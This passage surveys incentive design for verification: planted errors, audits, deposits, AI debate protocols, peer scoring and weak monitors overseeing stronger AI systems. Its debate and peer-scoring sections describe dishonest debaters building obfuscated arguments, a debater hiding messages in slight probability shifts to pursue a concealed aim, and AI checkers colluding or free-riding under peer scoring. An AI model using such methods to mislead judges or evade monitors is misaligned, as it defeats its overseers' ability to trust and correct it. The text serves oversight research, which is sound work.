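Recruiting more checkers doesn't help here either. Mamageishvili and Felten find that adding checkers doesn't change the chance that at least one of them looks, but it does lead authors to cheat more often. Each checker expects a smaller share of the reward, so checking is worthwhile only if cheating is more likely. In the paper's numerical example, with $1 billion at stake, cheating is almost four times as likely with 12 checkers as with one, though it still happens only about three times in a million.

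*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model with an AI author and an AI checker. The author gains from giving persuasive wrong answers, and the checker loses some reward for each check. A heavier penalty for the author lowers the equilibrium rate of checking. The proposed remedy is to keep adjusting both systems' rewards during training.

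They tested this on programming problems, using a controller that chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair had been doing. The share of attempts in which the author submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29% with the controller and stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards, though each method had only one training run. On a separate set of problems, the author trained with changing rewards again submitted wrong code less often, but it also solved fewer problems than one trained with a simple fixed reward because it declined to answer much more often. The experiment favours changing the rewards, but it hardly tests the dilemma because errors never became rare.

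### Planted errors

The dilemma arises because errors disappear, and an organiser can prevent that by deliberately submitting false claims. Mamageishvili and Felten note that if the organiser does this more often than the break-even rate, checkers will always check, however honest the real authors are. An ordinary author would not do this, because an author loses a deposit for each false claim that a checker catches.

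Yin and colleagues propose a similar remedy for incentive collapse. In a randomly chosen fraction ρ of items, the organiser replaces the AI's output with a wrong one whose correct answer it knows. It pays a bonus *b* each time the checker corrects one of these planted errors. For a check with a fixed cost, checking then pays if

ρ × q × b > c

Planting errors can make checking worthwhile however rare real errors are. Suppose a check costs 8 and always finds an error if there is one. If the organiser plants errors in 5% of items and pays a bonus of 200 for each one found, a checker earns an average of 10 per item, which covers the cost of checking even if real errors are one in a million. The organiser pays these bonuses plus the cost of making the planted errors.

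Yin and colleagues simulated the scheme on survey and protein data, where the organiser wants to estimate a statistic from labels that people have checked. The scheme matched the precision of the alternatives with a budget 70–80% smaller. But the simulated checkers chose their effort according to the model, so the savings depend on real checkers doing the same.

Planting errors less often wastes less of the checkers' time but requires larger prizes. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a market in which people pay strangers to run computations. TrueBit plants an error about once in every thousand tasks, so the prize for finding one has to be at least a thousand times the cost of a check. A tax on customers pays for these jackpots. The jackpots also attract people who want to win without checking, which the paper calls the system's "Achilles' heel".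 A checker can also save effort by copying somebody else's result. To prevent this, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots with proof that each participant ran the computation independently.

Planting errors often wastes checkers' time, because the planted items have no other use. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the organiser pays a fixed amount per item as well as the bonus. If the bonus is four times the fixed amount and planting errors costs almost nothing, the best share of planted errors is about 20% by their formula.

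In an example from Gersbach and colleagues, planting a software bug helps the organiser when the budget is tight. A real bug exists half the time and is worth 2 to the organiser, and each of two searchers can find it with probability one half. With a budget of 0.5, the organiser's expected gain is at most 0.088 without a planted bug. Moving part of the budget to a planted bug that anyone who searches is certain to find raises the gain to 0.111, because more people then choose to search. Above a budget of about 0.94, the bounty for the real bug attracts enough searchers by itself.

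Searchers also have to believe that the planted bug exists, especially if nobody finds it. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the organiser publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code, which works like a sealed envelope, and open it after the contest.

### When checkers recognise planted errors

Planted errors motivate checking only if checkers cannot tell which items contain them without checking. Suppose, as before, that the organiser plants errors in 5% of items and pays a bonus of 200 for catching one, but that the checker can spot half of them at a glance. Only about 2.6% of the items that look ordinary contain a planted error, so checking one earns about 5 on average and costs 8. The checker therefore collects the easy bonuses and ignores everything else. The organiser sees the checker correct half of the planted errors and may conclude that *q* is 50%, even though the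 checker catches no real errors.

The collapse is sudden because this check takes a fixed amount of effort. In Yin and colleagues' model, checkers can adjust their effort, so it falls more gradually. In the simplest version of the model, effort falls by a fifth if checkers think the chance that an ordinary item is planted is only 80% of the true rate. It falls to zero only when they can identify planted errors with certainty.

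Yin and colleagues consider two ways of making planted errors hard to recognise. The organiser can reuse the AI's real past mistakes, which look natural but are in limited supply. It can also alter correct outputs, which is easier to do in bulk but may leave a recognisable style. Altered outputs can still work if most of the effort is careful reading, as in proofreading, because a checker has to read the text to find even an easily fixed error. An AI checker may be harder to fool if its developer also used planted errors to train it.

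Zhao and colleagues also object that, although planted errors motivate lazy checkers, some checkers may lie about what they find, and someone then has to verify their reports. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine planted errors with peer scoring, so that no trusted judge is needed.

### Audits and deposits

An organiser can audit a random sample of a checker's work, but this gives the checker little incentive to check when errors are rare. If one output in a hundred contains an error and the organiser audits 5% of outputs, a checker who skips a check has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being caught missing an error. The penalty would have to exceed 16,000 to outweigh a checking cost of 8.

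Audits are more effective if they reveal whether the checker did the work. *Looking for Attention* (2025) argues that even strong penalties for detected fraud leave individual checkers with little incentive to check, and proposes random attention tests. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, checkers must post their results for certain items, which they can identify only by doing the computation. The organiser pays for correct posts even when there is no error. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the outputs of language models, makes checkers commit to their results before they learn which parts they must reveal. It also sends checking tasks in the same format as ordinary requests, so that workers cannot be lazy only when checking.

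These tests are possible because checkers in such systems repeat a computation, which produces numbers that a lazy checker could not guess. Someone who reads a mathematical proof and finds no error has no comparable evidence of having checked it.

Audits also work well against authors who cheat, since an audit does not depend on finding a rare accident. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) consider a company that runs a neural network for customers and could secretly substitute a cheaper one. The company puts down a deposit and loses part of it if an audit or an outside checker's challenge exposes the substitution. If cheating saves 8 per job and is detected 5% of the time, a loss of more than 160 deters it. If an honest company also has a 1% chance of being wrongly penalised, the loss must exceed 200.

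Customers' fees pay for the audits in TAO, so the audits continue even when every company is honest. But an auditor who approves a job without looking earns the same fee as one who finds nothing wrong after a careful check. Yao and colleagues assume that most members of each audit committee are honest. Without that assumption, the free-riding problem would move from the checkers to the auditors.

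Outside challengers in TAO also put down a deposit, which they lose if the challenge fails, and this discourages false alarms. With a reward of 100 and a deposit of 50, reporting a suspected error pays only if the checker thinks the challenge has more than a one in three chance of succeeding. A deposit of 100 raises this threshold to one in two. But the deposit gives nobody a reason to start looking for errors, because a checker who makes no challenges doesn't risk losing it.

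An author who cheats might also try to recover the lost deposit by reporting the cheating from a second account. Mamageishvili and Felten note that schemes prevent this in practice by destroying part of the deposit instead of giving all of it to the challenger.

### Penalties for misses

An organiser can pay checkers for the errors they catch, or pay them by default and withhold the money if they miss something. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares the two approaches in a model of private regulators that check AI companies on a government's behalf. Regulators choose whether to invest in good detection methods. Companies see this choice, and some behave safely only if their regulator has made this investment.

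A bounty fails in this setting because a good regulator deters the behaviour it would be paid to catch. In the model, the good regulator spends 1 on its investment and earns nothing, while a regulator that invests nothing breaks even. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, every regulator receives 1.2 but loses it if an unsafe company gets past. The good regulator then nets 0.2, and the one that didn't invest nets nothing. In simulations where regulators and companies imitated their more successful peers, bounties had almost no effect, while vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest, though not all.

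The government must keep paying even when every company is safe, and the regulators sometimes slow down companies whose products pose little risk. The government must also discover misses itself. If it discovered only half of them, a poor regulator would keep 0.6 on average and do better than a good one. The good regulator would do better only if the payment exceeded 2.

Vigilant incentives suit authors who respond to checking, but they are expensive when errors are accidents. If one output in a hundred contains an error and a check costs 8, the organiser has to threaten to withhold 800 if the checker misses an error, which means paying 800 for nearly every output. This is another case of incentive collapse, but Yin and colleagues' result assumes that payments cannot be negative, so a fine can avoid the problem. A fee slightly above 8, with a fine of 800 for each missed error, gives the checker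 the same incentive at about a hundredth of the cost. This works only if the checker can afford to lose 800 and the organiser finds out about every miss.

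## Proofs about AI systems that check each other

The schemes in the previous sections need someone who can tell whether a reported error is real. When an AI system's work runs to millions of steps, a person may find even a correct report too hard to confirm. In a debate, two AI systems narrow their disagreement until it is small enough for a judge to settle. Computer scientists have proved theorems about when this works, and economists have proved related theorems about AI systems that an organiser scores against each other.

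### Debate on a long computation

Suppose that Alice, an AI system, runs a simulation of 1,048,576 steps and reports the final state. Bob, another AI system, says that the report is wrong. The judge can check one step but not a million, so the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice also reports the state of the simulation at the halfway point.
2. If the final state is wrong, something went wrong either before halfway or after it. Bob says which.
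3. Alice reports the state in the middle of that half, and Bob again picks a half.
4. After 20 rounds a single step remains. The judge works it out, and Alice wins if it is correct.

If Alice told the truth throughout, every step is correct and Bob cannot win. If the final state is wrong, Bob can win by running the simulation himself and always picking a stretch that starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one.

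Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe this procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works only for simulations without randomness. They use the same idea to count prime numbers. Alice says how many primes there are up to some limit and up to half of it, and the debaters narrow the dispute until the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

Disputes outside mathematics can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Bob reviews Alice's code and says that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the live system runs.

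Irving and colleagues prove that debate can greatly extend the range of problems a judge can decide. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system supplies an answer and the judge checks it, together they can solve the problems in the class NP. If two systems debate for a polynomial number of turns, they and the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. These include simulations with exponentially many steps and perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

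The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies its rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates judged by people. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where this holds. Go is a convenient example because a game of Go is already a debate about who is winning, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems have that form.

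The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the two inputs, which takes log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for 1,048,576 gates. The paper also proves that debate can solve a problem efficiently exactly when the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These results again assume all-powerful debaters, and counting bits doesn't measure how hard each one is to judge.

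### Obfuscated arguments

Halving a dispute works only if Bob can tell which half contains the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that the dishonest side could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Factoring large numbers gives a simple example. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. Bob would have to factor the number to reliably pick the right range in every round. Nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time, and much modern encryption relies on that.

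Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues as if it were true. If the answer is wrong and the debater does this with ten independent subclaims, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The debater can therefore probably use at least one false subclaim to support the wrong answer, without knowing which one it is.

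The judge has no easy way to tell such an argument from an honest one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten random steps will miss it 99% of the time. Alice says an error is unlikely, and Bob says there must be one somewhere. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument, so a judge who always believed Bob would reject every long argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only arguments that would survive random checking. These arguments are either short enough to check or robust enough to fail only if they contain many errors. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified with such arguments. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something but be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

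### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One solution, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide an error in an unexplored part of the argument, because Bob can go through all of it. Honest debaters therefore need only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. However, the method works only if there is a complete argument that people could verify with enough time.

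Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to questions that people disagree about. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the organiser asks people about that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

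The final answer must not be too sensitive to such estimates. Let *K* be the largest factor by which a shift in the probabilities of individual judgements can grow by the time it reaches the final answer. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K². Even when this number is constant, it can be very large. The paper's formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

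Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets Bob express doubt without finding the error. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, the organiser compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she correctly says whether they are too high or too low.

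Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits that subclaim in the same way, Bob's estimate at the next level is off by about one point, so Alice gains very little from obfuscation.

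But Bob could raise the same small doubts about a true claim that depends on all ten subclaims. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. For a majority vote among studies, ρ is 4 when two-thirds of the studies support the conclusion. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, but Bob can still defeat false claims.

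The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth of the largest possible reward in the final round, so the training signal would be very faint. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

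*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits with a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim to debate further or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses.

Suppose the claim is that a majority of 99 papers are correct and support some statistical assumption, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has more than a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single mistake could overturn the claim, and Bob's chance of picking it may be only one in 50. Bob can then object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice loses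 even if the claim is true.

Each subclaim may itself need to be split. With five levels of splitting like the one in the first example, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom at least once in 1,024 debates on average, so about 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of catching a lie. Checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims.

Li and colleagues prove that this works for each individual question, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people for verdicts but cannot use knowledge of how they reach them.

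These savings disappear for a mathematical proof in which every step is essential. Suppose Alice halves a 1,024-step proof ten times. An error in either half invalidates the whole proof, so the sensitivity of each split is 2. If Bob doesn't know where the error is, he finds it in one of every 1,024 (2¹⁰) debates, which is no better than picking a step at random. For such proofs, it is better for Alice to write out every step and Bob to read them all. The newer protocols suit conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

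### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

A debater may want the judge to learn something besides the answer to the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can pursue such an aim without noticeably reducing its chance of winning. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and it is. She can choose true evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the correct verdict, but may also come to believe something about the cause that nobody has checked.

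The proof uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so Bob has to tolerate small differences. Alice can therefore shift each report slightly up or down to encode the hidden message. Below a certain size, the shifts barely affect her chance of winning. The information they carry grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until the judge could work out the whole message. Shifts half as large therefore need four times as many rounds to carry the same amount of information.

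As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object if Alice's reports have drifted in one direction over a window of recent rounds. An honest Alice defending a true claim then wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. A longer window exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. Under the paper's bounds, the window must exceed 256 rounds before the guarantee covers any of the shifts that the original protocol provably tolerates. Alice could also alternate upward and downward shifts in a pattern so that they cancel out in the average.

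Debates can also reveal information the organiser wants to keep secret, such as a dangerous solution to a problem. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) takes an impossibility result about hiding such solutions and extends it to debates in which the honest opponent has limited computing power. Hiding the solution only from the judge would not be enough, because the opponent might pass it on.

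Debate offers some protection against collusion because one side's gain is the other's loss, so Alice and Bob cannot both raise their scores by coordinating. Irving and colleagues note that remembering earlier debates doesn't change optimal play. But this argument covers only the scores. If both debaters want the judge to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage, they can both steer the debate that way while competing over whether the bridge is safe.

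### Predicting the judge's final opinion

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary. The predictor estimates what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. The adversary then gives the person an argument meant to move their opinion as far as possible from that estimate. For example, the predictor may estimate that the person will give a proof an 80% chance of being sound. The adversary points out a gap in the proof, and the person puts the chance at 30%. Training teaches the predictor to anticipate such arguments and continues until no new argument moves the person away from the prediction. The organiser then discards the adversary and uses the predictor.

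The stable prediction resembles a market price that already reflects all the news. For this to work, each model must maximize only its reward for the current step. Otherwise the adversary could release information in small pieces to collect more rewards.

One reader objected that market making is weaker than debate, because the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments rather than just decide which of two arguments is better. If each argument can cover only the sum of two numbers, debate can find the sum of a million numbers in about 20 rounds, while market making needs about a million arguments. This difference disappears if the person can also ask the predictor for the sums of smaller groups. A more basic limitation is that a person's opinion can be stable and still be wrong, for example if a false argument convinces them more than a true one.

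### Peer scoring

Unlike debate, in which a judge eventually checks something, peer scoring relies only on comparing the participants' reports with one another. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows how peer scoring could discipline AI systems whose goals are unknown.

Their two-agent example can describe two AI checkers reading a proof that has a 50% chance of being sound. If the proof is sound, neither checker finds an error. If it is flawed, one checker, chosen at random, finds the error and the other doesn't. The organiser wants to accept the proof only if neither reports an error. Both checkers want it accepted whatever they find, so the reward includes a term that cancels this preference.

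A checker with H believes that the other has H with probability 2/3 and L with probability 1/3. A checker with L is certain that the other has H. When a checker makes a report, the organiser looks up the beliefs that go with it and computes

score = 2 × (probability those beliefs give to the other's report) − (sum of the squares of the two probabilities)

This gives the following scores:

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
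|---|---|---|
| Checker reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Checker reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other checker is honest, a checker with H has an expected score of 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for reporting L. A checker with L has an expected score of 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. Telling the truth therefore raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases, and the organiser always makes the right decision.

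Bergemann and colleagues prove a much more general result, that if different types of agent always have different beliefs about the others, the organiser can get them to follow any rule they can carry out. It only needs to multiply the scores until they outweigh whatever the agents would gain by lying. Rewards for AI systems need not cost money, so the organiser can make them as large as necessary. But the organiser also has to know what each type believes, which is a strong assumption. In a version that researchers have tried on language models, an expert model supplies these beliefs instead.

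### Collusion under peer scoring

The theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium but not that it is the only one. The calculations in this subsection are original, not from Bergemann and colleagues, and use the scores in the table.

Suppose that agent 1 always says L and agent 2 always says H, whatever they find. They score 1 and 1/9. Agent 1 would get only 7/9 by switching to H, and agent 2 would get −1 by switching to L, so neither gains by changing. Yet the reports carry no information. The organiser rejects every proof and is right only half the time. Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because it scales the payoffs in this equilibrium and the honest one by the same factor.

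This arrangement earns the pair 10/9 in total, compared with an average of 4/3 if both are honest. Agent 1 benefits, since an honest agent averages only 2/3, but the two have no joint reason to choose it. They would do better if both always said H, which would earn them 7/9 each, or 14/9 in total. The organiser would then accept every proof. In a single round this deal is unstable, because either agent could raise its score from 7/9 to 1 by saying L.

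If the agents meet repeatedly and see each other's past reports, the deal can last. Suppose both go back to reporting honestly from then on if either breaks it. Breaking the deal gains an agent 2/9 once and loses it 1/9 in every later round, so neither gains overall by breaking it if the chance of another round is always at least two in three. Two copies of the same model might not need this threat, since they may tend to make the same choice.

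The organiser could try to remove the joint gain by paying each agent the difference between the two scores, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, as in debate. But then the agents have no reason to be honest. Reporting L lowers the other agent's score, and under this rule L is the better report whatever the agent has found and whatever the other agent reports.

Adding a third agent solves this problem. The organiser can score agent 1 against agent 2, agent 2 against agent 3 and agent 3 against agent 1, then subtract agent 2's score from agent 1's reward, and so on around the ring. No agent can affect the score subtracted from its own reward, so honesty remains an equilibrium, and the three rewards always sum to zero. Two of the agents could still collude at the expense of the third.

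Agents may also free-ride, which the example ignores because its agents learn H or L without effort. Suppose instead that checking a proof takes effort equivalent to losing 8 points. Against an honest partner, an agent that always says H without checking averages 11/18, while an honest agent averages 12/18 before counting the effort. The organiser must therefore multiply the scores by at least 144 to make checking worthwhile. If only one proof in 100 has an error, the multiplier rises to about 32 million, because an agent expects almost the same report from its partner whether or not it has found an error. Peer scoring therefore doesn't solve the problem of rare errors, at least with this scoring formula.

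### Coupled rewards

Bergemann and colleagues also show how an organiser can use the disagreement between two biased AI systems to correct both. Suppose a piece of work deserves 50 points and two AI reviewers both have this information, but the lenient one is biased towards a score of 53 and the harsh one towards 47. The organiser knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or what the right score is.

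Each reviewer's reward depends partly on the gap between the two scores. Bergemann and colleagues design these rewards so that in equilibrium the gap is a small, known fraction of the difference between the biases. If the fraction is a tenth, the reviewers give 50.3 and 49.7. The gap of 0.6 means that the biases differ by 6, so they must be +3 and −3, and the rewards offset them. There is no separate stage in which the reviewers reveal their biases. By choosing a smaller fraction, the organiser can bring both scores as close to 50 as it likes, but it then has to infer the biases from a smaller gap.

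Rewarding agreement alone would not achieve this, because both reviewers could settle on the same wrong score. The organiser also needs to know how the biases are linked, because the gap is only one number and there are two biases to correct. Suppose the organiser assumes equal and opposite biases, but the real ones are +5 and −1. The difference is again 6, so the rewards correct for +3 and −3, and the reviewers give 52.3 and 51.7 if they know each other's biases. The rewards don't correct the +2 bias that the reviewers share.

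If both reviewers had exactly the same bias, the gap would be zero however large the bias was, and the organiser would learn nothing from it. The theorem therefore requires opposed biases. The more one reviewer leans one way, the more the other must lean the other way, along a curve that the organiser knows, though the two biases need not be equal in size. Two models with similar training may well lean in the same direction, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not follow any such curve, and leave open how to couple rewards when they don't.

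### A weak monitor for a strong system

In another of their models, a weak AI monitor oversees a stronger AI system. The monitor can see how biased the stronger system is but cannot do the task itself, and it may have its own bias. The organiser's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one.

Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the stronger system's is 0.3. If the monitor can only approve or reject the stronger system's work, it approves, and the loss is 0.09. If the monitor can set the stronger system's rewards, it passes on its own smaller bias, and the loss falls to 0.01. But if the stronger system has no bias, approval leads to no loss, while letting the monitor set the rewards still leads to a loss of 0.01. Giving a monitor more power can increase the loss if the monitor is more biased than the system it oversees.

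The organiser can avoid this by offering the monitor a fixed menu of reward schedules, each of which cancels one possible bias in the stronger system. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the stronger system sometimes takes an extreme action that the monitor likes even less than the right one. The monitor therefore picks the correct schedule, and the stronger system takes the right action. The organiser needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. But the monitor must see the stronger system's bias exactly, and the proof treats the two as separate players, so it doesn't cover deals between them.

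## Experiments with people who compete or are paid to find faults

Some results in the studies below match what the theorems in the previous sections predict, and others are the opposite. Only one study, on test questions, had people check somebody else's work for errors. In the others, people picked numbers, wrote advertisements, provoked a chatbot or labelled pictures, so those studies are only indirect evidence about error-finding contests.

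### Rewarding the first or punishing the last

*Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2015) tested the prediction that a prize for first place and a penalty for last can be equally effective. In Innsbruck, 216 students competed for 20 rounds in groups of three or six, which a computer reshuffled each round. Each student chose a number to represent effort, and higher numbers cost more. The computer added a random amount between −44 and 44 to each number and ranked the totals.

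Some groups had a single top prize and others a single bottom prize. A third set had both, with a middle prize for everyone in between. The researchers chose the prizes so that every scheme paid out the same amount per person and had the same predicted effort, 73.33. The table shows how much higher the students' actual effort was under the other schemes than in groups with only a top prize, after adjusting for age, sex and attitudes to risk.

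| Group size | Bottom prize only | Top and bottom prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +7.8 | +9.6 |
| 6 | +11.4 | +20.5 |

In groups of three, the gap between the two columns is small enough to be due to chance. In groups of six, the combined scheme clearly produced the most effort and was the only scheme whose average effort came close to the prediction.

A likely reason is that students who make no effort lose little when there is only a top prize. Suppose that five members of a group of six choose the predicted effort. The sixth can expect to net about 60 points by doing the same. Based on the experiment's prizes, a sixth member who makes no effort would still net about 59 points with only a top prize, but 32 with both prizes and 5 with only a bottom prize.

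Many students did give up. With only a top prize, choices in groups of six clustered between 1 and 10 and between 81 and 90. With only a bottom prize, most students chose numbers in the middle, and few chose very low or very high ones. Students also reacted more strongly to coming last than to coming first. In groups of six with both prizes, students who had just come last raised their effort by about 16 points more than those who had finished in the middle, while students who had just come first cut theirs by less than 3 points.

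Dutcher and colleagues also calculated effort minus its cost, and the scheme that produced the most effort did not score highest on this measure. In groups of six, the average was 37 with only a bottom prize, 31 with both prizes and 14 with only a top prize. The difference between 37 and 31 could be due to chance.

A penalty for last place therefore looks useful for an organiser who wants every checker to read with reasonable care. But the students only had to pick a number, which is much simpler than checking a proof. They also all faced the same costs and couldn't refuse to enter, unlike real checkers.

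### Small contests and large ones

Gao, Bachrach and colleagues (2012), in *Quality Expectation-Variance Tradeoffs in Crowdsourcing Contests*, studied how many people should compete for one prize. Their model assumes that everyone is equally skilled, that more effort always means better work, and that the organiser uses only the best entry. With *n* contestants, the expected quality of the best entry is n/(2n − 1) times the prize. This fraction is two-thirds with two contestants and four-sevenths with four, and it falls towards a half as more people compete. Each extra rival makes winning less likely, so contestants put in less effort, and this loss outweighs the benefit of another entry to choose from.

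The organiser can also split four people into two pairs, give half the prize to the winner of each pair and use the better of the two winning entries. The model predicts that this design lowers quality, because each person competes for less money, but also makes it vary less.

The researchers ran each of the three designs 20 times on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers wrote short tourism advertisements for Nice. Each writer received $0.60 for a valid advertisement, and the bonuses in each contest totaled $0.80. Thirty other workers rated each advertisement, and peer scoring determined their pay. The researchers measured an advertisement's quality as the share of raters whose opinion of the advertisements rose after reading it.

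| Design | Writers' pay per contest | Predicted quality, as a share of the total bonus | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | $2.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| One group of four | $3.20 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Two pairs | $3.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The measured order was the reverse of the predicted one. The single pair was at a disadvantage, because the other designs cost 60% more and had four advertisements to choose from instead of two. The other two designs had the same number of writers and the same total pay, so they can be compared directly. Two pairs did better than one group of four, and the difference was statistically significant. Perhaps an even chance of winning $0.40 motivates people more than a one in four chance of winning $0.80, though the experiment did not test that explanation. Quality also varied less with two pairs than with a single pair, as the model predicts.

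In a separate test, Gao and colleagues compared a pair contest with a flat payment of $2 to a single writer. The better advertisement from each pair beat the flat-paid one on average, but the better of two would tend to beat a single one even if the contest hadn't made anyone try harder. The flat-paid writers also did much better than they would have with no effort, which is what the theory predicts. The researchers attributed this to a work ethic. They had first tried paying only the winners of the pair contests, but couldn't recruit enough writers that way.

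These results suggest that an organiser should be wary of using the model to choose the size of a contest. They are weaker evidence about the best number of checkers, because an organiser looking for errors usually wants every error that anyone finds, not only the best report.

### A bonus for the better of two reviewers

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people compete to review work that might contain errors when they built KINA, a test for AI models with 899 questions from 261 academic subfields. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, they blame many of the errors in earlier tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, on free-riding by reviewers on flat pay, which they call "lazy consensus".

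KINA's reviewers were graduate students and industry experts who had passed a two-round examination. The scheme worked as follows:

1. Two reviewers independently marked each question on six criteria, including factual accuracy, reliability of sources and logic.
2. Both received a base wage. The reviewer with the higher score also won a bonus, but only if that score cleared a minimum bar.
3. The organisers audited a random 5 to 10% of approved questions. If an audit found a flaw, both reviewers paid a penalty.

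Jin and colleagues prove a theorem about the bonus. Each reviewer in their model chooses between a careful review and a careless one. Being careful costs an extra ΔC and raises the chance of winning the bonus by Δp. This rise depends on what the other reviewer does, so Δp_min stands for the smaller of the two possible values. Being careful is then the better choice, whatever the other reviewer does, if the bonus *B* satisfies

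B > ΔC / Δp_min

This is Lazear and Rosen's condition for a two-player tournament, adapted to a choice between two levels of effort.

For a numerical example, suppose that a careless review is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 80, a careful one anything from 20 to 100, and that the bar is 50. A reviewer's chance of winning the bonus is then:

| | Other reviewer careful | Other reviewer careless |
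|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 43% | 55% |
| Careless review | 21% | 30% |
| Gain from being careful | 22 points | 25 points |

Careful review raises a reviewer's chance of earning the bonus by at least about 0.22 (Δp_min). If it costs the reviewer an extra $10 of effort, the bonus must exceed about $46. With a $50 bonus and two careful reviewers, one of them earns the bonus 86% of the time, so the organiser pays an average of about $43 per question on top of the base wages.

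Reviewers may also differ in how costly they find the work. If the extra cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, the theorem guarantees that a $50 bonus makes at least 55% of reviewers careful. To guarantee 90%, the organiser would have to pay a bonus of about $82.

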